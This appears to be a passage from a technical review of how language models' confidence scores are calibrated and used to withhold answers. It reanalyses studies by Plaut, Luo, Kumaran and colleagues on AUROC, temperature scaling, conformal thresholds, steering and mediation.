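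Part of this correlation comes from models that were close to guessing. Falcon 7B got about a quarter of the four-option questions right, and when a model is guessing, its confidence isn't useful. Without the three models that were right less than half the time, the correlation for the probability falls from 0.81 to 0.65. Mixtral, SOLAR and Yi 34B are clear exceptions to the trend, since they got 67% to 70% of the questions right but had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.64, while the less accurate Llama 3.0 8B reached 0.71. Plaut and colleagues expect the ranking to keep improving as models become more capable, which is plausible, but the evidence is limited to 15 models, many of them from the same families.

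Guessing may also explain the low AUROC on WinoGrande, which asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The 14 models averaged only 0.579, compared with 0.666 to 0.719 on the other datasets. This puzzled Plaut and colleagues because the models' accuracy of 59.3% was similar to that on other datasets, and they suspected that the deliberately tricky wording was to blame. But WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing gets about half of them right. The three Llama 2 models scored between 50.9% and 52.2%, so there was almost no knowledge for their confidence to reflect.

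### A threshold chosen on 20 questions

Plaut and colleagues then scored the same answers under two point systems. Both gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a withheld one, but a wrong answer lost 1 point in one system and 2 in the other. The formula for the best threshold gives 0.5 and 0.67 for these penalties, but those thresholds would reject few answers from models this overconfident. Plaut and colleagues instead chose the raw threshold that earned the most points on 20 labelled questions and applied it to the rest.

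With a penalty of 2, withholding answers below the threshold raised the average score of the 15 models by 31.8 points per 100 questions. Most of that gain came from weak models answering fewer questions. Falcon 7B went from −111.8 points to −5.7, but it would have scored 0 by never answering. Compared with the better of answering everything or answering nothing, the threshold gained only 5.6 points on average with a penalty of 2, and 1.7 with a penalty of 1. The benefit was largest for models with middling accuracy whose confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones well. With a penalty of 2, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 2.5 points to 27.9, while GPT-4o rose only from 59.9 to 61.4.

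The table gives the error rates on MMLU for a penalty of 2, worked out from the results of the 14-model version.

| Model | AUROC | Questions answered | Errors, all answers | Errors, answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.852 | 81.6% | 18.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.835 | 72.8% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.805 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.762 | 44.1% | 43.7% | 20.9% |
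| Yi 34B | 0.660 | 80.3% | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.645 | 50.0% | 47.3% | 37.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Yi 34B answered about the same share of questions, but the threshold cut GPT-4 Turbo's error rate by over 40% and Yi's by only about 13%. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B differed similarly, but answered a smaller share of questions. In Hu's content-moderation tests, keeping half of the answers also helped some models far more than others.

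Twenty questions is a small sample for choosing a threshold. GPT-4o would get fewer than three of them wrong on average, so its threshold depends on very few errors. In the 14-model version, GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.0 points without a threshold, 59.9 with one chosen on 10 questions, 65.2 with one chosen on 20, and 66.0 with one chosen on half of all the questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds weren't quite optimal.

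The test gives little evidence about when the models would choose to abstain. The experimenters prompted them to reply with a letter, without mentioning a penalty or the option to abstain, and afterwards recorded an abstention whenever the probability was too low. A high AUROC therefore shows that the probabilities contain information about correctness, but not that the model would use this information if it could decline to answer. Adding "I don't know" as an option would also change the prompt, and therefore the probabilities.

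### Temperature scaling for a single stated probability

Luo and colleagues tested whether calibration could rescue a badly calibrated score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question and then state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. There are no logits for such a number, so they treated "right" and "wrong" as two options with probabilities $s$ and $1-s$. Temperature scaling then becomes

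$$s_T = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\Big).$$

One test applied a confidence threshold to a version of the model whose training had rewarded only correct answers. It used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and the target was 75% accuracy on the answers kept. The model nearly always stated a very high confidence, and even answers with a stated confidence of 1 were right only 66.6% of the time on the validation questions, so no threshold could reach the target.

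The fitted temperature of about 47.9 lowered a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.51 and a stated confidence of 1 to 0.62. The top score was then much better calibrated, since 0.62 is close to the actual accuracy of 66.6%. But the highest possible threshold still accepted the same answers, with the same accuracy, so the target still could not be met.

The temperature of 47.9 reflects a numerical choice as well as the model's overconfidence. A confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so it would stay at 1 at any temperature. Since it ended up at 0.62, the calculation must have replaced 1 with a slightly smaller number, apparently about $1 - 10^{-10}$. If that number had been $1 - 10^{-6}$, a temperature of about 29 would have given the same result.

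Luo and colleagues conclude that a system meant to withhold doubtful answers needs a better ranking, and that calibration can't supply one. They therefore trained the model on its ranking directly. Their method pools $N = 1{,}536$ answers, 32 for each of 48 questions, and orders them by stated confidence. The answer with rank $r$, counted from the least confident, gets the weight

$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{N - j + 1}.$$

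The reward is $+\alpha_r$ for a right answer and $-\alpha_r$ for a wrong one. The weight $\alpha_r$ is about 0.0007 for the least confident answer and 7.9 for the most confident, so an error made with high confidence lowers the reward far more than one made with low confidence.

The table compares four versions of the model on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One set resembles the training questions, and the researchers had removed the necessary evidence from some of those training questions. The other set is the same dataset in its original form.

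| Training | ECE | Accuracy at 10% coverage | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 46.0% | 40.6% | 37.8% |
| Reward for correctness | 0.56 | 45.5% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Reward for correctness and a low Brier score | 0.05 | 53.5% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Reward for ranking | 0.24 | 66.0% | 63.2% | 57.2% |

Rewarding a low Brier score almost eliminated calibration error, but rewarding the model for ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence gave higher accuracy at every level of coverage. On questions where the three trained models were all right or all wrong, the model trained for calibration stated an average confidence of 0.45 when right and 0.39 when wrong. The model trained for ranking stated 0.89 when right and 0.52 when wrong.

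The ranking reward may cause some of the remaining calibration error. If an answer is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $\alpha_r(2p - 1)$. This grows with the rank whenever $p$ is above one half, so the reward favors very high confidence even in an answer that is only 60% likely to be right.

On MedQA, both models trained to report useful confidence reached the 75% accuracy target on the validation questions, but only by withholding nearly all their answers. The ranking model kept 3.0% of its answers on both the validation and test sets, with 78.9% accuracy on each. The calibration model kept 1.7% on the validation set, with 81.0% accuracy, and 1.4% on the test set, with 72.2% accuracy. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the ranking model controls errors more reliably.

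The test had too few answers to support that conclusion. The percentages come from 30 right answers out of 38 for the ranking model and 13 out of 18 for the calibration model. One more right answer would have put the calibration model at 77.8%, above the target. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 75% would get at least 30 out of 38 right more than a third of the time. The evidence for better ranking is stronger on the larger benchmarks, where the advantage also held for Llama-3.1-8B and across repeated runs.

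### Passing doubtful questions to a larger model

When confidence is low, a system can also pass the question to a larger model instead of withholding the answer. In such a cascade, a small model answers first. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the question goes to a larger model, and the last model in the chain may abstain. Most questions then never reach the larger model, which takes more compute to run.

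Low confidence in the small model is not a sufficient reason to pass a question on. Suppose that the small model has a probability $q_S$ of being right, the large one $q_L$, and using the large one costs $k$ points. With a penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer, replacing the small model's answer pays when

$$(1 + c)(q_L - q_S) > k.$$

With $c = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, the large model is worth using only if it is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the small model. This is true of a question where the small model's probability of being right is 0.5 and the large model's is 0.9, but not of one where they are 0.3 and 0.35. A rule based only on the small model's confidence would send the second question to the large model before the first. Abstaining on the second question would be better, because neither probability reaches the 0.5 threshold for answering.

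For answers of several tokens, the cascade also needs a way to combine token probabilities. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which tested FLAN-T5 models, uses quantiles of the token probabilities instead of their product or average. A low quantile reflects the least probable tokens in an answer, and an additional model can learn from several quantiles when to pass a question on.

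Calibration matters in a cascade because one system has to compare probabilities from several models. Platt scaling works poorly on raw probabilities that crowd together near 1. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) therefore transforms the top probability $p$ into

$$-\ln(1 - p)$$

before fitting the logistic curve. The transformation turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, which are equally far apart.

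The earlier example of thirty answers, ten at each of these levels, shows the effect.

| Raw probability | Accuracy | Logistic curve on the raw probability | Logistic curve after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the untransformed version would pass every question to the next model, while the transformed version would keep the ten answers at 0.999. The numbers in this example fit the transformation perfectly, but real data will not. AUROC is 0.767 with either curve.

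### Scores that use more information

Several methods improve the ranking by measuring something other than the probability of the chosen answer. One combines the entropy of the model's output with a correctness probe. Entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. It learns from answers that people or programs have already marked. A logistic regression can then combine the two:

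$$q = \sigma(a H + b\,r + c),$$

where $r$ is the probe's output. If two answers have the same entropy but the probe gives them 0.9 and 0.4, the combined score can separate them, which no rescaling of the entropy could do.

The combination helps only if the probe has learned something the output probabilities don't already contain. It also needs labelled answers and access to the activations, which rules out most hosted models. A probe may learn which topics the model is bad at instead of how to detect individual errors. That would still raise AUROC on a mixture of topics, as in the earlier example of geography and law, but the gain could disappear on a topic absent from the probe's training data.

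Similarity-based estimators need neither labels nor token probabilities. They sample several answers to the same question and measure how closely these agree. In its simplest form, the confidence in answer $i$ out of $m$ is its average similarity to the others:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \text{sim}(a_i, a_j).$$

The similarity between two answers can come from a language model that predicts whether one implies the other, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as agreement. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) develops measures of this kind. If the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the score is the share of the other samples that give the same answer.

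Luo and colleagues measured how much this simple kind of agreement adds by taking the model trained only for correctness and changing just the confidence score. On the two sets of questions in the table above, ranking by stated confidence gave 45.5% accuracy at 10% coverage, ranking by length-normalised log-probability gave 56.0%, and ranking by agreement among eight answers gave 78.5%. At 25% coverage, the accuracies were 42.0%, 48.0% and 73.4%, in the same order.

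This gain was larger than the one from retraining. The model trained for ranking reached only 66.0% at 10% coverage when it used stated confidence, although combining that training with agreement gave the best result, 82.0%. Measuring agreement requires eight answers per question instead of one. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answers then agree as much as correct ones would.

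### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives the right error rate on one sample may not do so on new questions. Conformal abstention allows for this by choosing the threshold slightly more cautiously than the labelled sample alone would suggest. Suppose that there are $n$ labelled questions, and let $w(\tau)$ be the number of wrong answers with a score of at least $\tau$. The method takes the lowest threshold for which

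$$\frac{w(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The probability that the system answers a new question and gets it wrong is then at most $\alpha$. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new answer is wrong.

In the ten-answer example, one of the five answers at 0.99 was wrong, as were three of the five at 0.90. With $\alpha = 0.2$, accepting all ten would give $5/11 = 0.45$, which is too high. Accepting only the first five gives $2/11 = 0.18$, so the threshold is 0.99. Strict limits need large samples. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the system would have to abstain on everything, because even with no wrong answers among the ten, the fraction is $1/11 = 0.09$.

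The guarantee holds even when the scores are uncalibrated or poor, but with poor scores the method has to withhold more answers to meet it. A strictly increasing calibrator doesn't change which answers the method accepts.

The limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, not of the answers given. The two rates can differ greatly when coverage is low. In the MedQA test, the ranking model answered only 38 of 1,273 questions and got 8 wrong, which is 0.6% of all questions but 21% of the answers given. A user who sees only those answers cares about the second figure. Limiting it requires a different procedure, such as a statistical test of the error rate among accepted answers at each candidate threshold.

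The guarantee also assumes that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Random draws from the same source satisfy this assumption, but a change of topic, language or user population can break it. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all questions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a system that receives equal numbers of geography and law questions could meet the guarantee while giving wrong answers to 20% of the law questions and none of the geography questions.

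## Experiments in which the model itself decides to abstain

To test whether models use their own confidence when deciding to abstain, researchers have to let them decline to answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues report early signs of a link between uncertainty estimates and abstention on medical questions, especially harder ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the link in four phases and intervened in two of them.

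Researchers conclude from these experiments that models compare an internal confidence with a threshold and abstain when the confidence is below it. They also found that calibrated confidence predicts a model's abstentions much better than raw confidence does. This is surprising because temperature scaling has little or no effect on how answers rank by confidence.

### Forced answers

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 difficult factual questions with short answers. Kumaran and colleagues turned them into four-option questions by having a small model, Gemma 3 12B, write plausible wrong options. They used 1,000 questions to fit the temperatures and another 1,000 for the experiments.

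The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all of which answered without a reasoning stage. Llama 3.1 70B was also tried but excluded because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The results therefore describe models that abstain fairly often when they have the option.

In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. Their confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The temperature was fitted to minimise ECE, which was then 0.046 for GPT-4o and 0.049 for Gemma. The table gives the results on the 1,000 experimental questions.

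| Model | Accuracy | Fitted temperature | Raw ECE | Calibrated ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 4.1 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 5.1 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.631 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 29.3 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 4.9 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.703 |

DeepSeek needed an extreme temperature, and its calibration worsened the most on new questions. Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.0065 on the calibration questions at the fitted temperature, but 0.107 on the experimental questions. Unless the first figure is a misprint, the temperature suited the calibration questions much better than the experimental ones.

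### Two AUROC values for Gemma

The AUROC values in the table differ from those in the main account of the results, which are 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.81 for Gemma, 0.83 for DeepSeek and 0.89 for Qwen. Elsewhere, Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 for Gemma.

The lower values measure how well confidence in the chosen answer separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's 0.631 comes from the 1,000 experimental questions, and the 0.62 comes from an analysis of its activations on 1,999 questions. Kumaran and colleagues describe the higher values only as the AUROC "at the optimal scaling temperature" and don't explain how they computed them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, an earlier 2025 study, used almost the same wording for two-option questions, where temperature can't affect AUROC.

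The higher AUROC values may come from comparing options instead of answers. Each question has one right option and three wrong ones, so 1,000 questions provide 1,000 right options and 3,000 wrong ones. AUROC would then be the chance that a randomly chosen right option has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

A rough calculation shows that this could produce 0.81. Gemma chose the right option on 55.1% of questions, and about 15% of all the wrong options were ones it chose. Assume that chosen options always have higher probabilities than unchosen ones, and that a chosen right option beats a chosen wrong one 63.1% of the time. If an unchosen right option beats an unchosen wrong one with probability $q$, then

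$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.551\,(0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.631) + 0.449 \times 0.85\,q \approx 0.52 + 0.38\,q.$$

The result is 0.71 if $q$ is 0.5 and 0.90 if $q$ is 1. To get 0.81, $q$ would have to be about 0.76, which is plausible because the right option is often the model's second choice. The same calculation gives ranges that include the higher values for the other three models. This is only a reconstruction, but it would explain why each model has two such different values.

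The lower values are the relevant ones for abstention, since a model that abstains withholds the answer it would have chosen. Gemma's confidence is therefore only a weak guide to whether its answers are right. Kumaran and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.97 between Gemma's confidence and its error rate, but they computed it from the averages of 14 bins. Averaging removes the variation between individual answers, so a well-calibrated score can correlate almost perfectly with the error rate across bins and still rank individual answers poorly.

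### Free abstention

In the second phase, the models received the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. According to the prompt, some questions might have no correct option, the model should choose 5 if no option was clearly correct, and it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a correct option, so some abstentions may have occurred because the prompt led the model to judge every option wrong, rather than because it had low confidence in its own answer.

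| Model | Abstentions | Accuracy, forced answers | Accuracy, answers given | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 55.1% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 67.7% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 65.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The accuracies for Gemma and Qwen in this table are calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues report 60.5% and 73.1%, which don't match those counts. They also report DeepSeek's coverage as 83%, although the model answered only 18% of the questions.

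All four models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer, but Gemma's gain of two percentage points could be due to chance. An external confidence threshold would probably have selected questions better. If GPT-4o's confidence scores for right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.746 means that a threshold keeping the same 43.4% of questions could have reached an accuracy of about 82%, compared with 69.1% for the questions GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o either used its confidence inefficiently or abstained partly for other reasons.

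Kumaran and colleagues modelled the decision with a logistic regression on the calibrated confidence $C$ from the first phase:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\, C).$$

They used the first-phase confidence because the model produced it before it had the option to abstain. They also fitted versions with other predictors. The indifference point is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. With confidence as the only predictor, this point is $-\beta_0/\beta_C$.

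The reported indifference point for GPT-4o is about 77%, which matches the coefficients of the full model. The published coefficients for confidence alone give 56%, so the exact value is uncertain. Under the scoring rule used earlier, 77% would be the right threshold if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 points. Gemma's 38% would be right if a wrong answer lost only 0.6 points, though both models had the same instructions.

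The change from answering to abstaining is gradual. With a coefficient of −4.87, GPT-4o would abstain on about 73% of questions when its confidence is 20 points below the indifference point, and on about 27% when it is 20 points above.

### Other influences on abstention

Confidence was a better predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions than the alternatives Kumaran and colleagues tried. They compared predictors by pseudo-$R^2$, which is

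$$1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the likelihood of the observed decisions under the fitted regression, and $L_{\text{null}}$ is their likelihood if every question has the same chance of an abstention. Confidence alone had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106. Question difficulty had 0.019, features of the question's wording and topic 0.017, and the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia 0.005.

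The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these numbers, because some of the alternatives were crude. The Wikipedia measure scored each question by its similarity to short article summaries, and the search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which all got a score of zero. The features of wording and topic kept only 23% of the variation in the original representation. Confidence could therefore outperform all three and still leave out much of what drives abstention.

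Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations in the first phase, just before the model answered, when it had no option to abstain. These activations predicted its later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77 when the analysis controlled for both calibrated and stated confidence, and 0.75 when it also controlled for the probabilities of all four options. This suggests that the activations contained information related to the later decision that the answer probabilities didn't. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what that information is.

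Adding the fifth option also sometimes changed which of the four real options was most probable. When Qwen answered, its first-phase choice was still the most probable real option 90.4% of the time, compared with 76.7% when it abstained. DeepSeek's figures were 91.7% and 67.4%, and Gemma's were 77.5% and 66.9%. *Second Guess* (2026) bases an abstention method on the same effect in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt adds an "I don't know" option, these models' answers tend to stay the same on questions they can answer correctly and become unstable on others.

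Kumaran and colleagues interpret the instability as a sign that the models reassess the options when confidence is low. A simpler explanation is that two options with almost equal probabilities can switch rank after any change to the prompt. Under either explanation, the confidence measured in the first phase is sometimes for an answer that the model would no longer give.

### Raw and calibrated confidence as predictors

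Kumaran and colleagues compared raw and calibrated confidence by fitting a separate regression for each, controlling for difficulty, the Wikipedia measure and the wording features. The table gives the pseudo-$R^2$ for abstention in the second phase.

| Model | Controls only | Controls and raw confidence | Controls and calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.143 |
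| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.121 |

For GPT-4o, raw confidence added only 0.019 to the controls, while calibrated confidence added 0.109. For Qwen, raw confidence added almost nothing. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that calibration gives "a better external decoder of the model's latent confidence representations". On this reading, the temperature-scaled score is closer than the raw score to the internal quantity the model uses to decide whether to abstain.

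A simpler explanation is that the regression models the log-odds of abstaining as a straight line in confidence. Spreading out scores near 1 can therefore improve the fit without changing their order, as in the earlier example of thirty answers. On a two-option question, a temperature of 4.1 turns a raw confidence of 0.9999 into 0.904 and one of 0.99 into 0.754, which widens the gap between them from 0.01 to 0.15.

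Suppose a model answers 400 two-option questions, 100 at each of four confidence levels.

| Raw confidence | Log-odds of raw confidence | Calibrated confidence, T = 4.1 | Abstentions per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.754 | 70 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.904 | 40 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 0.967 | 20 |

When a logistic regression predicts abstention from the model's confidence, calibrating that confidence raises the pseudo-$R^2$ from 0.081 to 0.151. Calibration leaves the questions in the same order, so the AUROC for predicting abstention is 0.763 with either score. Using the log-odds of the raw confidence gives a higher pseudo-$R^2$, 0.171, and this transformation needs no labelled answers.

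The log-odds can also be used to test the two explanations. With two options, temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by $T$. Multiplying the regression coefficient by $T$ cancels this, so raw and calibrated log-odds fit equally well. Log-odds are also a natural scale for the decision to abstain, because a model that always outputs its most probable token abstains when the fifth option has the highest logit.

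Kumaran and colleagues say they ruled out an effect of scale, because the difference remained after they standardised both scores. Standardising subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. A regression with an intercept can always undo this linear change, so standardising could not have affected the fit. It also leaves scores near 1 just as compressed relative to the rest.

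Other results from the study suggest that scale is the main cause. Kumaran and colleagues measured the correlation between log-probability confidence and stated confidence before and after calibration. Pearson correlation, which depends on the distances between scores, roughly doubled, rising from 0.174 to 0.316 for GPT-4o and from 0.145 to 0.373 for Gemma. Spearman correlation, which depends only on order, changed little, with its range across the four models going from 0.17–0.47 to 0.23–0.51. DeepSeek, whose temperature of 29.3 stretched the scores the most, had the largest gain in pseudo-$R^2$.

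Scale may not account for the whole difference, because the Spearman correlations would not have changed if calibration had kept the answers in the same order. Temperature scaling can reorder four-option questions, as shown earlier. The raw score may also differ because Kumaran and colleagues describe it as the plain probability of the answer token, which is not necessarily rescaled over the four options. Either difference could add information about abstention.

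A reanalysis could separate these effects. The first step would be to rescale the raw probabilities over the four options, so that the two scores differ only in temperature, and compare their AUROC for predicting abstention. The second would be to fit a flexible curve from raw confidence to abstention on some questions and test on others whether calibrated confidence improves the predictions. If it does, the reordering of questions contains information about abstention; otherwise, the gain came from the scale. Kumaran and colleagues have published their data and code, so this might not need new model runs.

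A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids the problem by relying mainly on AUROC. Kumaran explains that the log-probabilities are calibrated there only to put average confidence on a common scale, which is easier to defend than the claim about a better decoder. Until someone does the reanalysis, the difference between 0.153 and 0.063 is good evidence that calibrated confidence suits this regression better, but weak evidence that it is closer to what the model uses.

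### Steering Gemma's activations

A correlation between confidence and abstention can't show that one causes the other, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma by adding a fixed vector to its activations at one layer.

To build the vector, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstention option present. For each one they calculated a margin,

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_5,$$

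where $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the calibrated probabilities of the real options and $C_5$ is that of abstaining. They averaged the activations for 25 questions with high margins, did the same for 25 with low margins, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. At each layer they scaled the vector to 3% of the size of the activations there, then multiplied it by a factor between 0.5 and 2.

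Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 other questions without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is strong evidence that activations along this direction affect abstention, but less clear evidence that the direction represents confidence. The high-margin questions had an average confidence of 0.64 in the best real option and 0.12 in abstaining, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the low-margin ones. The vector therefore combines confidence in an answer with a tendency to choose option 5. Most of the contrast comes from confidence in the answer, but the tendency to choose option 5 could have a large effect on abstention by itself.

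Kumaran and colleagues chose activations from the second phase because steering vectors usually come from the setting where they are applied. A stricter test would build the vector from the first phase, when the model had no option to abstain, and apply it in the second. Kumaran's follow-up did something similar with the newer Gemma 4, building a vector from activations that preceded any mention of abstention in the prompt. Steering with this vector shifted the model's later decisions, but the vector was based on stated confidence, not on log-probabilities.

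### The mediation analysis

Steering could reduce abstention by raising the model's confidence or by making it more willing to answer at the same confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these two effects with a mediation analysis, which divides the total effect of an intervention into the parts that pass through measured variables and the remaining direct effect.

Their first mediator was the change in the margin:

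$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i \le 4} C_i - \Delta C_5.$$

The second mediator was the change in policy, which is the change in the predicted chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence. They report that the first mediator accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the second for 26.2%, and conclude that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence.

The first mediator can't support this conclusion because it contains the probability of the outcome. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it always output the most probable option. It abstained exactly when $C_5$ was higher than each of the other four probabilities, which is when the margin was negative. $M_1$ is the margin after steering minus the margin before it, so $M_1$ and the starting margin together determine whether the model abstains.

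Almost any intervention that changed how often Gemma abstained would therefore appear to work through $M_1$. Suppose a vector halved the odds of option 5 (abstaining) without changing the relative probabilities of the four real options. Before steering, Gemma's average probabilities were 0.37 for the best real option and 0.25 for abstaining. The vector would lower the probability of abstaining to 0.14. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the best real option would rise to 0.42, and $M_1$ would be 0.16. The analysis would count this as a redistribution of confidence, even though the best option's share among the four real ones would still be 49%.

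Kumaran and colleagues recognise the same problem in the fourth phase. Confidence measured with the abstention option present correlated at −0.91 with abstention. They conclude that this confidence already reflects the decision, so they used first-phase confidence to predict behaviour in that phase. The argument applies equally to the mediator.

The percentages are also hard to interpret as shares of the total effect. On the log-odds scale, the effect through the first mediator was −0.55, the effect through the second was −0.22 and the direct effect was −0.32. These add up to −1.09, but the total effect was −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues note that such parts need not add up to the total in a logistic model. One reason is that adding good predictors to a logistic regression tends to enlarge the other coefficients, so the parts and the total come from regressions on different scales. As percentages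 of their sum, the three parts would be 50%, 20% and 29%.

After controlling for question difficulty, the estimated share of steering's effect on abstention that passed through confidence was still about 71%. But this control doesn't fix the problem that the confidence measure included the abstention option. A better mediator would be the model's confidence in the best real option after rescaling over the four real options, which Kumaran and colleagues already calculated when they compared the first two phases. If steering changed this confidence, and the change predicted abstention, there would be much stronger evidence that steering affects abstention through confidence.

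### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the prompt set a confidence threshold, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The prompt instructed the models to estimate the probability that their answer was right without writing it down, answer if that probability was above the threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

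Higher thresholds made all four models abstain more, though Gemma needed a different prompt. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold, but it may not usually do so.

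First-phase confidence still predicted which questions the models would skip. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.105, and adding calibrated confidence raised it to 0.241. The regression also gives the instructed threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain:

$$t_{50} = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times C + d \times D,$$

where $C$ is the confidence in percent and $D$ the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so that easier questions have higher values. The coefficient $d$ adjusts for this difficulty score. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and no adjustment for difficulty. With a confidence of 80%, it would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%.

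The last two columns give $t_{50}$ at 80% confidence. Kumaran and colleagues report values for $D = 0$, which describes only the hardest questions. The final column uses the average difficulty instead.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Hardest questions | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | similar |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 96% |
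| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 70% |

GPT-4o abstained far too often. According to the fitted model, it would abstain half the time at 54% confidence even when the threshold was zero. Kalai and colleagues found the opposite problem with stated penalties, where models answered far too often. The wording may explain some of the difference, since asking an all-knowing model for advice sounds more attractive than saying "I don't know".

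Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as essentially well calibrated because its scale is close to 1 and its shift close to 0. But when the prompt required 96% confidence and DeepSeek's confidence was 80%, it still answered an average question about half the time. It also responded weakly to changes in the required confidence. Raising the threshold from 20 points below $t_{50}$ to 20 points above it would increase DeepSeek's abstention rate only from about 38% to 62%, compared with about 23% to 77% for Gemma with its selected prompt.

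The scale also depends on the calibrator. Kumaran and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's scale of 1.80 as a sign that the model gives its own confidence nearly twice as much weight as the threshold. But confidence enters the regression after temperature scaling. A higher temperature would bring the scores closer together and so increase the fitted coefficient, raising the scale without any change in the model's behaviour. The scale measures the model's weighting only if the calibrated score matches the probability that the model compares with the threshold.

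The regression also cannot establish Kumaran and colleagues' claim that the instruction left the model's internal confidence unchanged. They measured first-phase confidence in a separate run that had no threshold, so the later instruction could not have affected it. This measure still predicts abstention, which shows that some of the ranking carries over between prompts, but the instruction could still have shifted the model's internal confidence.

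Raising the confidence threshold by 10 points increased the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o gave by only about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 0 to 90 would add roughly 10 points. If the model had answered only when a well-calibrated confidence met the threshold, at least 90% of its answers at a threshold of 90% would have been right.

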